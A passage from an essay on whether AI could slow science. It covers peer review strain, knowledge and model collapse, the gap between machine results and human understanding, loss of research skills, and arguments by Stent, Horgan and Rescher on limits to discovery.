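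Another finding from the study doesn't depend on when researchers adopted AI. Kusumegi and colleagues scored the complexity of each abstract by sentence length and syllables per word, and used publication in a peer-reviewed journal or conference as a rough sign of quality. More complex prose went with a better chance of publication among papers written without AI, but a worse chance among AI-assisted papers. They found the same reversal in referees' scores for the 7,243 papers submitted to ICLR 2024, a machine learning conference.

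*Large language models reshape the language of science* (Lin, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) examined 21.36 million abstracts and found that words became sharply more complex in 2024 while sentences became simpler. Elaborate prose used to take effort, and authors who took care over their writing had often taken care over their research, so it was some evidence of a good experiment, though never strong evidence. Kusumegi and colleagues worry that editors who lose this signal will rely more on the reputations of authors and universities, which would cancel some of the help that AI gives to outsiders.

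Their study also contains some evidence against the fear that AI will concentrate attention on famous papers. In February 2023, Microsoft added an AI chatbot to its search engine, Bing. Compared with visitors from Google, people who came to arXiv from Bing after the change opened books 26 percent more often, and the papers they opened were slightly newer and less cited than before.

### Peer review under strain

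Every submission makes work for reviewers. If each paper needs three reviews, a researcher who submits three papers a year instead of two needs nine reviews instead of six. Reviewing keeps up only if that researcher also reviews 50% more papers. In Princeton University's *Response to ASAP Request for Information* (2025), a letter to the offices of two US senators, Kapoor and Narayanan wrote that submissions to AI conferences had risen tenfold since 2015, and that the volume of papers had stressed reviewing "to the breaking point".

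Castellacci and colleagues cite an audit of 2.5 million biomedical papers that found one invented reference for every 2,828 papers in 2023, and one for every 277 in the first weeks of 2026. Invented references are still rare, but confirming that a reference exists is about the easiest check there is, so harder-to-detect errors probably get through more often. *AI in scientific publishing* (2026), a July article in *Science*, reports that publishers now need extra human effort to check AI-generated papers, which makes publishing slower and more expensive.

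Editors can't simply set AI-assisted manuscripts aside for closer inspection, because authors rarely disclose that they used AI. According to Castellacci and colleagues, only 1.5 percent of medical manuscripts disclose it, and disclosure lowers a manuscript's perceived quality by 0.32 points on a five-point scale.

### Good predictions from a wrong theory

Narayanan and Kapoor also worry about papers that contain no errors. Astronomers who believed that the planets circle the Earth kept their theory accurate by adding epicycles, small circles on top of the main orbits. The rival theory, with the Sun at the centre, won because it was simpler, not because it predicted better. AI could supply similar fixes in every field, and researchers might keep a wrong theory for longer because its predictions were excellent. In one experiment, a neural network trained on 10 million planetary orbits predicted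 orbits very well without finding the law of gravity that produces them.

Accurate predictions have also helped better theories win acceptance. Kepler's elliptical orbits predicted the planets' positions much better than epicycles had, which helped settle the debate over whether the planets orbit the Sun. Similarly, if a neural network predicts something far better than the accepted theory does, the theory must be missing a pattern in the data. Whether researchers look for that pattern depends on the incentives that Narayanan and Kapoor criticise.

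### Knowledge collapse

Wasted effort and entrenched theories would slow science, but knowledge would stop growing only if AI did something worse, such as shrinking the shared body of knowledge that people and machines both learn from.

Peterson (2024), in *AI and the Problem of Knowledge Collapse*, models the effect of relying on language models, which tend to give typical answers. People in the model can investigate the full range of what is true or use a cheaper AI answer that favours the middle of it, and their findings together form public knowledge. A 20 percent discount on AI answers leaves public beliefs 2.3 times further from the truth than no discount. However, public knowledge in the model consists of only the 100 most recent findings, so whatever people stop looking for soon disappears, whereas scientific libraries lose much less. People can also return to the full range once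 they notice that unusual knowledge is valuable, so knowledge collapses only if too few of them notice.

The range of ideas in AI models can shrink as well. In a 2024 *Nature* paper, Ilia Shumailov and colleagues repeatedly trained generative models on the output of earlier models. *The tragedy of the cognitive commons* (Kallel and El Louadi, 2026) describes how the rarer parts of the data gradually disappeared. This can happen because a sample may miss rare ideas. If an idea appears in 1 percent of texts and the next model learns from 100 of them, there is a 37 percent chance that none contains it, and a model that learned only from those texts could not recover it. This "model collapse" depends on unchecked machine text replacing human text, so the rare idea survives if developers keep the original texts.

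*RAG Collapse* (2026) describes a newer form of collapse that needs no retraining. Some AI systems look up documents before they answer, and their answers become less varied when those documents contain the systems' own earlier answers. Software that detects AI writing would not solve this, because a person can write an article themselves and still take all its substance from a chatbot.

In *AI, Human Cognition and Knowledge Collapse*, the economists Acemoglu, Kong and Ozdaglar (2026) present a model in which general knowledge can collapse even when AI gives excellent advice. A doctor in their model needs both general medical knowledge and knowledge of the particular patient, and the second is useless without the first. Working out a difficult case gives the doctor both, and some of the general knowledge reaches other doctors. But the doctor is rewarded only for treating the patient. Once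 an AI system can diagnose the patient, the doctor studies less and adds less to the profession's general knowledge.

Let X be the stock of general knowledge, E the amount that people's efforts add in one period, and D the rate at which the world changes and makes old knowledge obsolete. Then

next X = 1 / (1/(X + E) + D)

If D is 0.1 and X starts at 5, people have to add 5 in every period to keep X at 5. If they stopped learning, X would fall to 3.3 after one period and to 1 after eight.

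Whether X can fall all the way to zero depends on how strongly people react to weaker rewards:

1. When X is small, keeping it steady takes an effort proportional to X².
2. The reward for effort is then proportional to the square root of X, because knowledge of the particular case is worth little without general knowledge.
3. If effort responds to reward with an elasticity of ε, effort is proportional to X^(ε/2).
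4. When ε is above 4, effort therefore shrinks faster than X² as X falls, so people add too little to maintain even a small stock, and it disappears.

An elasticity of 4 means that people whose reward falls by 10 percent cut their effort by about a third. If the elasticity is above 4, general knowledge may still persist if it starts high enough, but sufficiently accurate AI makes it collapse from any starting point. If the elasticity is below 4, more accurate AI still reduces general knowledge, but it settles above zero. Kallel and El Louadi point out that nobody has measured the elasticity.

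The best evidence for the mechanism comes from Stack Overflow, a website where programmers answer each other's questions in public. The number of questions fell by about a quarter, relative to comparable sites, in the six months after ChatGPT's release. Kallel and El Louadi accept that this fits the model, but programmers may have moved the same reasoning to private chats and company wikis, where nobody can count it. Programmers who save time on routine questions could also spend it on harder problems whose solutions they do share.

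Acemoglu and colleagues designed their model for everyday decisions such as investing and treating patients, and it fits science less well. Scientists get their jobs and prizes for adding to general knowledge, whereas a doctor adds to it as a by-product. When the economists assume that contributions to general knowledge rise only with the square root of effort, the critical elasticity doubles to 8. The laws of physics also don't drift, so D is zero and the stock of general knowledge can't shrink, however little people add. Where a computer can check results, as with formal proofs, the economists allow AI to produce general knowledge itself, and the stock then never falls to zero.

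In *Your LLM needs a grandmother*, Robbins objects that each generation in the model consists of identical people who never overlap with the next. Robbins argues that including older people who pass on what they know would change the conclusions about when knowledge is stable. The objection seems fair for science, where professors train their successors over many years.

For fields where the danger is real, the economists propose making AI advice deliberately less accurate, if necessary after a period without any. Kallel and El Louadi consider this politically impossible and prefer the economists' other remedy, better pooling of what people learn. AI could do some of the pooling, but a single system for everyone would worsen learning about at least one subject compared with several specialised ones, according to *How AI Aggregation Affects Knowledge* (Acemoglu, Lin and colleagues, 2026).

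### Using AI to check and filter

Copying other people's knowledge is easier than learning from the world, but a population that only copies can't notice when the world changes. In a classic model, copying therefore spreads until the population is no better off than it was without copying, a result known as Rogers' paradox. *Who Pays for the Knowledge Models Copy?* (2026) reports simulations by Collins and colleagues in which people can also copy from an AI system. The paradox remains unless people learn for themselves whenever a copied answer fails. Reliance on AI does much less damage where people discover failures quickly.

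AI could help find errors in research. Narayanan and Kapoor mention two projects, Black Spatula and YesNoError, that use it to check published papers for mistakes, and they have built tests for AI agents that try to reproduce results. Kusumegi and colleagues suggest "reviewer agents" that would check methods and claims. In AIChE's *LLMs Enable Scientists to Publish Faster, but Quality Is a Question* (2026), Mathijs de Vaan, who worked on the preprint study, says this is the next thing to investigate.

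A commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum's repost of *Could AI slow science?* objects that the essay discusses AI similar to the language models of July 2025, while the heads of AI companies forecast far more capable systems. Much of the essay's evidence on errors is even older. Better systems would probably make fewer mistakes and catch more of other people's, but they would not by themselves change how universities hire. The objection therefore applies more to the worry about errors than to the worry about incentives. In *Why AI will not speed up science (yet)*, Blekhman draws a comparison to the productivity paradox, when companies bought computers for years before economists could find any effect on growth. If the comparison holds, a period without visible gains would be a delay rather than a stall.

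Even a mediocre AI filter could make up for a flood of papers. In the worst case, the field whose members can read 1,000 papers a year would face 10,000, of which only 50 are important. A filter that passes 80 percent of the important papers and 10 percent of the rest would leave 1,035 to read. Readers would then find about 39 of the 50, compared with 10 before the flood. But a filter trained on past successes may pass only 10 percent of the most original papers, in which case readers would find those no more often than if they had picked papers at random.

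## The case that science could continue while human understanding stops

Too many papers are a problem only if people have to read them. If machines also filtered, checked and built on the results, science could go on without human readers. That would sustain science if reliable results are enough to count as scientific knowledge, but stall it if knowledge requires people who understand it.

Discovery and understanding differ, as the physicist Iulia Georgescu points out in *Science Needs Scientists*. A person can learn from a reliable source that a sealed can will burst in a fire, but someone who understands gases can also work out what will happen to a can with a hole in it or one left in a freezer. Philosophers disagree about which of the two science should aim for. *Why and How to Do Science When AI Is Better at It* (Heidari and Mohseni, 2026) contrasts the view that science progresses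 by accumulating knowledge with the philosopher Finnur Dellsén's view that it progresses when scientists can correctly explain or predict more of the world.

*Philosophy of Autonomous Science* (Krenn and Champion, 2026) describes a test of scientific understanding proposed by the philosophers Henk de Regt and Dennis Dieks. Under this test, scientists understand a phenomenon if they have a theory of it whose typical consequences they can recognise without an exact calculation. The test does not require the scientist to be human, so a machine could in principle pass it.

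### Lem's black box

In the same 1964 book in which he predicted a shortage of scientists, Stanisław Lem also saw that people might get results without understanding how they were produced. He wrote that people had once understood their own tools, such as a hammer or a bow. By his time nobody understood every device in use, but society as a whole did, because somebody knew how each one worked. He expected cybernetics to end this. Engineers would build "black boxes", machines about which they knew only which inputs led to which outputs. Even the designer would not know what went on inside, mainly because nobody would need to.

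Lem compared the engineers of his day to a man who refuses to jump over a ditch until he has measured gravity and the strength of his own muscles. Another man just jumps. His brain does the equivalent of the calculation, but he could not write it down. Lem wanted his intelligence amplifier to work like the second man, turning problems into solutions without formulating a theory.

But the jumper finds out immediately if he has misjudged the ditch, whereas a mistaken scientific result can go unnoticed for years. Lem saw a further difficulty in a self-regulating steelworks that the cyberneticist Stafford Beer had proposed. A black box running the steelworks might lay off workers or bankrupt a competitor because this helped it produce steel. It would not detect the harm, and nobody could find out about the harm by asking it. So even a machine that does its task perfectly can need somebody outside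 it who understands enough to object.

### Interpreting other people's discoveries

In *Catching crumbs from the table*, a one-page story in *Nature*, the science fiction writer Ted Chiang (2000) imagines an editorial in a journal that last received original research 25 years earlier. "Metahumans", whose genes were altered before birth at their parents' request, now make the discoveries. They share their findings through a digital brain-to-brain link that ordinary people cannot use, and the translations into human language puzzle even the most brilliant human readers.

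The human scientists who remain in the field interpret metahuman work. Some decipher the translated papers, and others take metahuman devices apart to find the physical principles behind them. A third group monitors metahuman laboratories from a distance. It is studying a collider under the Gobi desert with a metahuman neutrino detector that nobody in the group fully understands.

Critics in the story compare this to Native Americans researching how to smelt bronze when European steel tools were already available. The fictional editor replies that interpretation adds to human knowledge just as original research did. Humans might also spot uses that metahumans overlook, such as a therapy that would gradually raise an ordinary mind to their level. Since the metahumans are altered people and not machines, some people in the story still understand the new science, and understanding has stopped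 only among unaltered humans.

Krenn and Champion think that science is about to enter such a world, and describe a case from Krenn's research. Hundreds of physicists had spent 20 to 30 years designing detectors for gravitational waves, which are tiny ripples in space. Krenn and two colleagues had an AI system search for new designs, and it found more than a dozen that should, in theory, be more sensitive. The physicists could check the designs by hand and with software, but after half a year of analysis they still could not explain why the designs worked.

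Krenn's research group has had more success in quantum optics. The group used to need weeks to understand a computer-designed experiment. It then built an algorithm, Theseus, around de Regt's test. Theseus represents each experiment as a graph, a network of points and lines, and removes everything inessential. When it solved a problem about creating entanglement, a quantum link between particles, the researchers immediately saw why the solution worked and extended it to more complex cases. People can therefore understand more of what a machine finds if they ask for solutions in a form they can grasp.

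AI may not always be able to express its findings in equations people can read. Manyika mentions AI Feynman, a program by the physicist Max Tegmark and colleagues that recovered 100 physics equations from data. Physicists already knew those equations and could read them, so the result doesn't show that a readable equation exists for every phenomenon. People look for simple models because their memories are small and they calculate slowly. A machine without these limits might have no simple model to pass on.

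Krenn and Champion's remedy is a "Teacher AI" that would explain discoveries at a level people can follow, answer their questions and set exercises to test what they had learned. They prefer this to inspecting the machine's internal workings, since people don't learn from each other by examining neurons. But they wonder what would motivate scientists who had become students instead of explorers.

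### Illusions of understanding

Scientists might not notice that their understanding had stopped growing. In *Artificial intelligence and illusions of understanding in scientific research* (2024), the anthropologist Lisa Messeri and the psychologist M. J. Crockett argue that AI tools make people vulnerable to believing that they understand more than they do. They describe three such illusions.

People under the illusion of explanatory depth believe they understand a phenomenon more deeply than they do. A biologist whose AI model predicts a disease with 97 percent accuracy might conclude she understands it, although the model may bear little relation to the process that causes the disease.

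Scientists under the illusion of exploratory breadth believe they are considering every testable hypothesis when they are considering only those that AI can test. For example, a psychologist who replaces volunteers with a chatbot can ask it thousands of survey questions but can't watch how it behaves in a crowded room. Similarly, when social scientists moved their studies online, questionnaires became more common and measurements of behaviour less common, because questionnaires are easy to put on a website.

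The illusion of objectivity is the belief that an AI tool has no point of view, or that it can represent everybody's. An editor might trust an AI referee to be free of favouritism, even though it reflects the views in its training data and the choices of its developers.

The evidence is strongest for the illusion of explanatory depth. In one experiment that Messeri and Crockett cite, people who read that scientists understood a phenomenon well rated their own understanding of it higher, without grounds. In others, people who searched the internet for explanations overestimated what they knew themselves. These experiments show that the illusion is common, but they did not measure how often it affects scientists who use AI in their own fields. Messeri and Crockett leave open whether expertise protects against it.

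More accurate AI would not remove the illusion of explanatory depth and might make it worse, because users have fewer reasons to doubt a model that is nearly always right. Colleagues could expose the illusion with De Regt's test by asking the biologist to say, without running the model, what would happen under new conditions.

### An oracle that is always right

Heidari and Mohseni assume that AI is more accurate, less biased and more efficient than human researchers, whereas most warnings about AI in science depend on its mistakes. They imagine an oracle that answers every question correctly but never explains its answers. It can supply a vaccine against a new virus, a proof of a famous conjecture or the structure of an unknown protein. Most people would use the answers, and Heidari and Mohseni think they should. But people would still have to choose the questions, and they couldn't explain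 why the vaccine worked or continue the research if the oracle disappeared.

Such a world would lack what they call durable collective human understanding, a shared grasp of how and why the world works, distributed across a community of human inquirers who pass it on to new members. No individual has to understand everything, but each part must be understandable to somebody. Archiving the results doesn't make the understanding durable, because each new generation has to acquire it again. The community must be able to explain its claims, challenge them, and do the necessary work without depending wholly on one AI system.

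Heidari discloses that she took the wording of this definition, with minor changes, from suggestions by Anthropic's Claude. This is consistent with the paper's rule that researchers may delegate a task to AI if the scientific community can still understand, defend and contest the result, and keeps the skills to do so.

Heidari and Mohseni distinguish verified findings from understood ones. A finding is verified once somebody or something has checked it by a method the field accepts, such as replication or formal proof. It is understood once people in the field can also explain, defend and contest it.

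Whether science is accelerating can depend on whether we count verified findings or understood ones. Suppose researchers in a field have 10,000 verified findings, understand all of them, and add 500 a year. AI then raises the number of newly verified findings to 5,000 a year, but people can still absorb only 500. Ten years later, the field has 60,000 verified findings, and people understand 15,000 of them, or a quarter. Verified findings are accumulating ten times as fast as before, while the number understood is growing at the same rate. Understanding therefore keeps growing even as the share of findings understood falls. It would stop growing only if people stopped learning, or forgot as much as they learned.

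To keep track of findings that no one understands, Heidari and Mohseni propose that every paper reporting a result found by AI should state whether any human can explain that result. Papers that rely on unexplained findings should say so too. Funders would pay researchers to explain such findings, starting with those whose failure would do the most damage and those on which many others depend. These statements depend on scientists judging their own understanding, and Messeri and Crockett give reasons to distrust such judgments. Heidari and Mohseni answer that reviewers and examiners can question the authors and catch false claims of understanding.

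### Objections to requiring human understanding

If AI could find a cure years sooner on its own, more people would die if we insisted on human understanding. Heidari and Mohseni reply that doctors may use a treatment before anyone understands it. Doctors used general anaesthesia for more than a century without a full account of how it works, and they still use lithium this way. A drug that passed its trials could go to patients as a verified finding while researchers looked for the explanation.

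This reply addresses the use of a cure better than the search for one. Heidari and Mohseni allow AI to propose treatments, but they want people to choose among the proposals and interpret the results, which takes time. If a disease kills 100,000 people a year and human involvement delays the cure by six months, 50,000 people die in the meantime. In emergencies, they would let society suspend the requirement for understanding if the stakes are exceptional, the decision is democratic and public, and explaining the results gets priority later. Many common diseases have exceptional stakes, so either the exception would cover much of medicine or somebody would have to tell patients that their disease did not qualify.

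Heidari and Mohseni also argue that understanding saves lives, because it helps people anticipate failures. Clinical trials can miss rare dangers. If one patient in 1,000 suffers a side effect, a trial that gives the drug to 3,000 people has about a 95 percent chance of including at least one case. If the rate is one in 30,000, the chance is about 10 percent. A doctor who knows how the drug works may know which organ to watch. An AI system that outperforms people at everything would presumably identify it too, but Heidari and Mohseni reply that the system's accuracy might not carry over to new fields and that it might not share human aims, so people need a way to check it that doesn't rely entirely on AI. They concede that this argument would be weaker if somebody could prove that the systems were reliable and had the right aims.

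A second objection is that scientists already depend on experts whose work they can't follow, so depending on AI is nothing new. Heidari and Mohseni answer, much as Lem did in his remark about society, that when a chemist trusts a statistician, there is a person who understands the work and whom others can question and hold responsible, while with the oracle nobody understands it. This is a good answer for an oracle that never explains itself, but it is weaker for a Teacher AI, which the chemist could question for as long as she liked and which might explain statistics better than her colleague. She still couldn't hold it responsible, since current AI systems have no reputation or career to lose.

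AI systems could perhaps belong to the scientific community, in which case their understanding would count. Heidari and Mohseni reply that it would still not be human understanding. This is true by definition, so their argument depends on why human understanding matters. They argue that science serves human ends and that people can't govern a world whose workings they can't explain or dispute. They add that people should decide which questions science pursues, even if an AI could predict perfectly what people value. Similarly, a perfect forecast of an election could not replace the vote, because the winner's authority comes from the voting.

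These are strong reasons for people to direct science and keep up with it, but they don't show that science would have stalled if people fell behind. Chiang's metahumans explain phenomena and make discoveries, and it would be odd to deny that they are scientists. Machines that explained, criticised and extended their own results would have a similar claim to being scientists. Heidari and Mohseni call human understanding an indispensable aim of science, but not the only one. A reader who agrees could say that machine science was failing at that aim while achieving others.

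### Losing the skill to do research

The oracle could do lasting damage if people came to rely on it and then lost it. Manyika reports that Pushmeet Kohli, who writes about AI and scientific reasoning, cites E. M. Forster's story *The Machine Stops* as a warning against passive reliance on systems people can't interpret. In the story, humanity depends on a machine for everything and can't repair it when it breaks down.

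Scientists might lose their skills in this way because they acquire them through routine work. DeBardeleben gives the example of a supervisor who asks a junior researcher to run a series of simulations and interpret the results. The supervisor wants the results, but the junior researcher also learns methods and judgment. After many failed runs and flawed datasets, a scientist knows what normal results look like and can recognise strange ones. If an AI agent runs the simulations, the supervisor gets the same results sooner, but the junior researcher doesn't learn from the work. Jedlička (2026) warns in *Quo Vadis?* that scientists pass on some tacit knowledge that they can't fully write down, so an archive could not replace it.

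Human understanding would disappear gradually. Suppose scientists work for 40 years and their ages are evenly spread. A field that stopped training newcomers would lose a quarter of its experts after 10 years, half after 20 and all after 40. If AI became unavailable after five years, the remaining experts could resume research and teach others. If it became unavailable after 50 years, people would have to relearn the field from the written record.

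Losing every AI system at once is unlikely, since several companies and countries have their own. Trained people are needed more immediately to check results. One AI system can check another, but DeBardeleben points out that agreement between models doesn't establish that an idea is sound if the models share training data and tend to fail in the same ways. Without trained people, a mistake common to all the systems might go unnoticed.

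Science has lost skills before, and few researchers could do by hand the calculations that their statistical software performs. Heidari and Mohseni reply that in such cases the understanding passed to other people, such as the specialists who write the software. Earlier tools also took over single steps and left people to judge the outcome, whereas AI can perform the whole research cycle, including the criticism that would reveal its errors. They give the example of the four-colour theorem, according to which any map can be coloured with four colours so that neighbouring regions differ. Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken proved it in the 1970s with a computer that checked more cases than any person could. Mathematicians came to accept the proof partly because people had designed its strategy and could understand the program.

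There is still little direct evidence for loss of skill. Heidari and Mohseni cite an experiment by Shen and Tamkin on people learning to use a new programming library, a collection of ready-made code. Those who had AI help later understood the concepts less well and were worse at finding errors, and they had not saved a significant amount of time. DeBardeleben cites payroll data that show a widening employment gap for American workers aged 22 to 25 in occupations exposed to AI, mainly because employers are hiring fewer of them. The gap is largest where people use AI mostly to automate work. This study is descriptive and doesn't establish that AI caused the gap. Neither source measures whether scientists are becoming worse at research.

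DeBardeleben relays a remedy from aviation and nuclear control: keeping some steps manual so that operators stay in practice. Heidari and Mohseni want young researchers to do the formative parts of their work without AI until they are competent. Both remedies take time, and a professor who trains students slowly will publish less than a rival who uses AI agents and can later hire those students. Heidari and Mohseni therefore want universities to reward mentoring and funders to pay for it.

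### What working researchers think

In *有了AI，人的科研能力是否会退化* (母, 2026), a forum from the newspaper Guangming Daily, six Chinese researchers disagree about the danger that people's research ability will decline now that they have AI.

Chen Xiaole, who studies peptides (short chains of amino acids), says that human understanding won't stop. Isolating one active peptide used to take weeks or months. Chen Xiaole describes a team that used AI to narrow thousands of sequences down to 96 promising ones and then tested 20 in the laboratory. In Chen Xiaole's view, this frees researchers for work that needs scientific judgment. Chen Xi, who maps the brains of zebrafish, uses a language model to challenge assumptions. When images of brain slices would not line up, Chen Xi asked the model what would follow if the errors were systematic and not random. It listed several possible causes, and the team then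 had to check each one.

Zhang Zhengde, who works on large physics facilities, thinks AI can help preserve expertise. Researchers have to turn what they know from experience into explicit rules before an agent can analyse data from a neutron source. This answers the worry about tacit knowledge, but only for the knowledge people manage to put into words. In tests on five materials, an agent Zhang helped develop matched human experts and worked about five times as fast.

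Others are worried. Luo Tao, who supervises graduate students in hydraulic engineering, says that many now ask a language model for research topics. Luo finds that the suggestions look polished but mostly rearrange existing work, while the best questions in the field come from observations such as an unexpected crack in a dam. Miao Dongjing, who works on precision measurement, expects people to lose their sense of where an error might be before they lose the ability to correct one, because correction follows standard procedures while that sense depends on years of experience. Ye Tao predicts that the gap between researchers will widen, because those who hand over their reasoning to AI will lose the ability to work independently, while those who use it to challenge their own conclusions may think more deeply.

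The optimists Chen Xiaole and Chen Xi both learned to do research before they had AI tools, so they already knew what to ask and how to check the answer. Their success shows that AI need not weaken a trained scientist, but it is much weaker evidence about students who have never worked without AI. Heidari and Mohseni suggest that doctoral students should analyse data live in their examinations and criticise work they haven't seen before. Universities that kept comparable results over several years could find out whether those skills were declining.

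## Whether nature itself sets a limit to discovery

Some writers think nature itself limits discovery in a way that extra intelligence can't overcome, unlike a shortage of scientists, a flood of papers or a loss of skill, which limit the people who do science. The molecular biologist Gunther Stent and the journalist John Horgan expected the great discoveries to run out, in which case AI would only make them run out sooner. The philosopher Nicholas Rescher expected discovery to continue forever but to require more and more resources, which AI would need too. Stephen Wolfram, a physicist who runs a software company, argues that some outcomes can be found only by running every step that leads to them, so AI would have no shortcut to them.

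### Stent and the end of molecular genetics

In *The Coming of the Golden Age* (1969), Stent generalised from the history of his own field. He divided that history into four periods, according to separate 1970 reviews by the Caltech professors Dickerson and Delbruck. In the Classic period, a gene was an abstract idea. In the Romantic period, even physicists wondered whether heredity would require new laws of nature. The Dogmatic period began when James Watson and Francis Crick worked out the structure of DNA in 1953, and by the 1960s the field had reached its Academic period, respectable and dull. In *The History of Neuroscience in Autobiography*, Stent (1998) recalls that he went into biology as a romantic himself, hoping that genes would reveal "other laws of physics", and he describes the molecular biology he had loved as "killed by success".

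Stent thought other sciences would end too. Chemistry and biology study a limited range of things, so they would soon have no deep problems left. Physics has no such boundary, but its experiments were becoming too expensive or impossible, and its ultimate goal was becoming less clear. Mathematics is also open-ended, because Gödel's theorem rules out a complete set of axioms, but Stent doubted that the human brain had evolved to handle the mathematics of the future.

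Dickerson complains that Stent is inconsistent in saying that biology will end because its subject is finite and physics because its subject is infinite. The two arguments are compatible, but AI would affect them differently. Faster researchers would use up a finite subject sooner. But Stent's doubt about mathematics concerns evolved brains, which machines don't have, so it is no reason to expect machine mathematicians to stall.

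Stent's forecast for genetics failed almost immediately. Jonathan Beckwith isolated the first gene the same year the forecast was published. In 1970 Hamilton Smith found an enzyme that cuts DNA at a specific site, and in 1972 Paul Berg spliced a bacterial gene into a virus. Genotopia's *“Recombinant Gold” teaser* calls the forecast one of the most spectacularly inaccurate in the history of modern science. But the mistake was easy to make, since even experts would have struggled to predict these advances. In *What Viruses Might Do for a Living*, the physician and essayist Lewis Thomas thinks it highly improbable that any of the brightest biochemists of the late 1960s would have thought of recombinant DNA, even if they had met every night for weeks to guess what would come next.

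Sydney Brenner, who helped discover messenger RNA, partly defended Stent in a 1994 Web of Stories interview. He still believed that biologists had solved the problems of molecular biology in outline by the 1960s, but added that the routine work that follows creates important problems that nobody can foresee. By his count, people had thought at least ten times that they had solved DNA replication. Each time, they found that the cell needed something more, such as a step that corrects copying errors.

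The best reply to the idea that AI would finish science sooner is that new instruments and techniques raise new questions, even though AI might work through a field's known questions very quickly. Nobody in 1969 could ask what happens when a bacterium carries a human gene. This doesn't prove that the supply of questions is endless, and Stent was right that no later discovery has replaced the double helix. He moved on to studying the nervous system of the leech because he had come to see the brain as the last exciting frontier of biology.

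### Horgan's map of reality

According to a review in Salon (1996), Horgan was a writer at *Scientific American* when he read Stent's book and began to fear that the great era of discovery was over. His own book, *The End of Science* (1996), makes a narrower claim than Stent's, about pure science, the attempt to understand the universe, and mostly leaves applications aside. In *Why I Think Science Is Ending* (1997), he summarises the argument and answers his critics.

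Horgan names several limits on science, including money, politics and the human mind, but he thinks the greatest barrier is science's past success. Physicists have found the basic particles and forces, cosmologists have a history of the universe since the big bang, and biologists have natural selection and DNA. Horgan believes that this map of reality is essentially true and will still hold in 1,000 years. Later scientists can fill in details, but they can't discover evolution again. AI could overcome the limits of the human mind, and perhaps some of the financial ones, but it couldn't remove this barrier.

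Scientists who want a revolution anyway turn to what Horgan calls ironic science, which offers interesting opinions but never converges on the truth because nobody can test it. His main example is string theory, in which all matter consists of tiny vibrating strings. He writes that an accelerator powerful enough to detect them would have to be 1,000 light years around. The Large Hadron Collider is 27 kilometres around, and string theory's natural energy scale is roughly a million billion times higher than the collider can reach. A ring with magnets of the same strength would therefore need to be two or three thousand light years around, so Horgan's figure is about right.

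Advanced AI couldn't build that accelerator ring, but it might find a way to do without it. Physicists have tested some theories about extremely high energies by watching large tanks of water for decaying protons. They saw none, which ruled out the simplest of those theories. Finding such indirect tests is a matter of thinking, so AI could help, though there may not be one for every theory.

Critics usually answer Horgan by saying that physics also looked finished in the 1890s, and Narayanan and Kapoor might say the same. He replies that physicists of the time were still arguing about whether atoms exist. He also thinks it is a mistake to expect rapid progress to continue because it has lasted a few centuries, since those centuries may have been a fluke. In *Is Science a Victim of its own Success?*, an essay for the American Physical Society, he quotes Richard Feynman's remark that the age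 of discovering the fundamental laws of nature will never come again. Horgan's reply about the 1890s removes one reason to expect more revolutions, but it isn't evidence that there will be none.

Thirty years later, Horgan's record is mixed. No experiment has confirmed string theory, and no theory of consciousness has won general acceptance. However, in 1998 two teams of astronomers announced that the expansion of the universe is speeding up. The cause, called dark energy, is still unknown, but it accounts for about two thirds of the energy in the universe. Horgan considers a discovery more fundamental the more widely it applies in space and time, and by that definition dark energy is about as fundamental as a discovery can be. He could answer that it adds something unexplained to existing physics without overturning it, because Einstein's equations already allowed for such an effect.

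He was less accurate about medicine. He wrote that cancer mortality had been flat for 50 years, and took this as evidence that applied science was nearing its limits. But the American death rate from cancer had peaked in 1991, and it has since fallen by about a third. He also called the dream of fusion power vanishingly faint. In 2022 an American laboratory got more energy out of a fusion reaction than its lasers had put in, but commercial fusion power does not yet exist.

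Horgan stands by his thesis in Flux's *Science was always threatened by human limits* (2026), where he says he wasn't pessimistic enough, though a few developments give him hope of revolutionary advances. Experimental History's *Science will only end once we've licked all the objects* repeats some of his complaints about the state of science but disputes his assumption that reality is the main limit on discovery. If the main limit is how people organise research, better organisation could revive fields that look exhausted.

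### Rescher's law of rising effort

In *Scientific Progress* (1978), Rescher rejected the idea that discovery comes to an end. He expected each further step to cost more than the last, partly because researchers need ever more powerful instruments to reach phenomena that earlier instruments missed. He inferred his law from the historical record, as Cotton-Barratt explains. Resources for science had grown exponentially, while the number of first-rate discoveries had grown by about the same amount each year. The number of discoveries therefore grows as the logarithm of the resources:

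F = k log₁₀ R

Here F is the number of first-rate discoveries so far, R is the total effort so far, and k is the number of discoveries that each tenfold increase in total effort brings. With k = 10, the costs rise like this:

| Total effort | First-rate discoveries | Effort spent on the latest ten |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 30 | 900 |
| 10,000 | 40 | 9,000 |
| 100,000 | 50 | 90,000 |

If the number of first-rate discoveries grows with the logarithm of total effort, discoveries never stop, because a logarithm has no upper limit. Suppose a field makes ten such discoveries each time its total effort rises tenfold. While yearly effort doubles every ten years, each ten discoveries take 33 years. If yearly effort stops growing after the field has made 30, the next ten take 130 years and the ten after that take 1,300.

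Now suppose that AI multiplies yearly effort by ten at that moment and that effort then stays constant. The next ten discoveries take 13 years, but the ten after that take 130. The field will never be more than ten discoveries ahead of where it would have been without AI. If AI multiplied effort by a thousand, the lead could never exceed 30 discoveries.

Rescher's law is nearly the same as the idea production function if λ is 1 and each first-rate discovery raises knowledge by the same percentage. With β at 3, a tenfold rise in total effort would eventually multiply knowledge by the cube root of ten, or about 2.15. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Nicholas Rescher* describes a similar law he proposed for published information, in which knowledge grows as the logarithm of information. Under this law, going from one million papers to two million adds no more knowledge than going from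 1,000 to 2,000.

The evidence for Rescher's law depends on who decides which discoveries are first-rate. If historians and prize committees pick about the same number for every decade, the total will rise steadily whatever happens in science. Price's doubling times, about ten years for science and twenty for very good work, suggest a milder law, in which good work grows as the square root of effort. Ten times the effort would then bring a field from 30 discoveries to about 95, rather than the 40 expected under Rescher's law. Counts of leading contributors to nineteenth-century mathematics and physics fit Rescher's law fairly well, except in each field's early years, when a square root fits better. Extra effort therefore seems to produce more in new fields than in old ones.

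Discoveries would probably take AI more and more effort too, but the pace need not slow while total research effort grows fast enough. Genewein and colleagues estimate that effective compute grows tenfold a year. If the field in the example mostly needed thinking and its research effort grew at that rate, it would make ten first-rate discoveries every year, instead of ten every 33 years, for as long as that growth lasted.

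New instruments can also make later steps cheaper. Sequencing a human genome cost about $100 million in 2001 and costs less than $1,000 today. Geneticists have not made 100,000 times as many first-rate discoveries as a result, as Rescher could point out, but cheap sequencing let them compare whole genomes, a young field where discoveries were easier to make.

### Computational irreducibility

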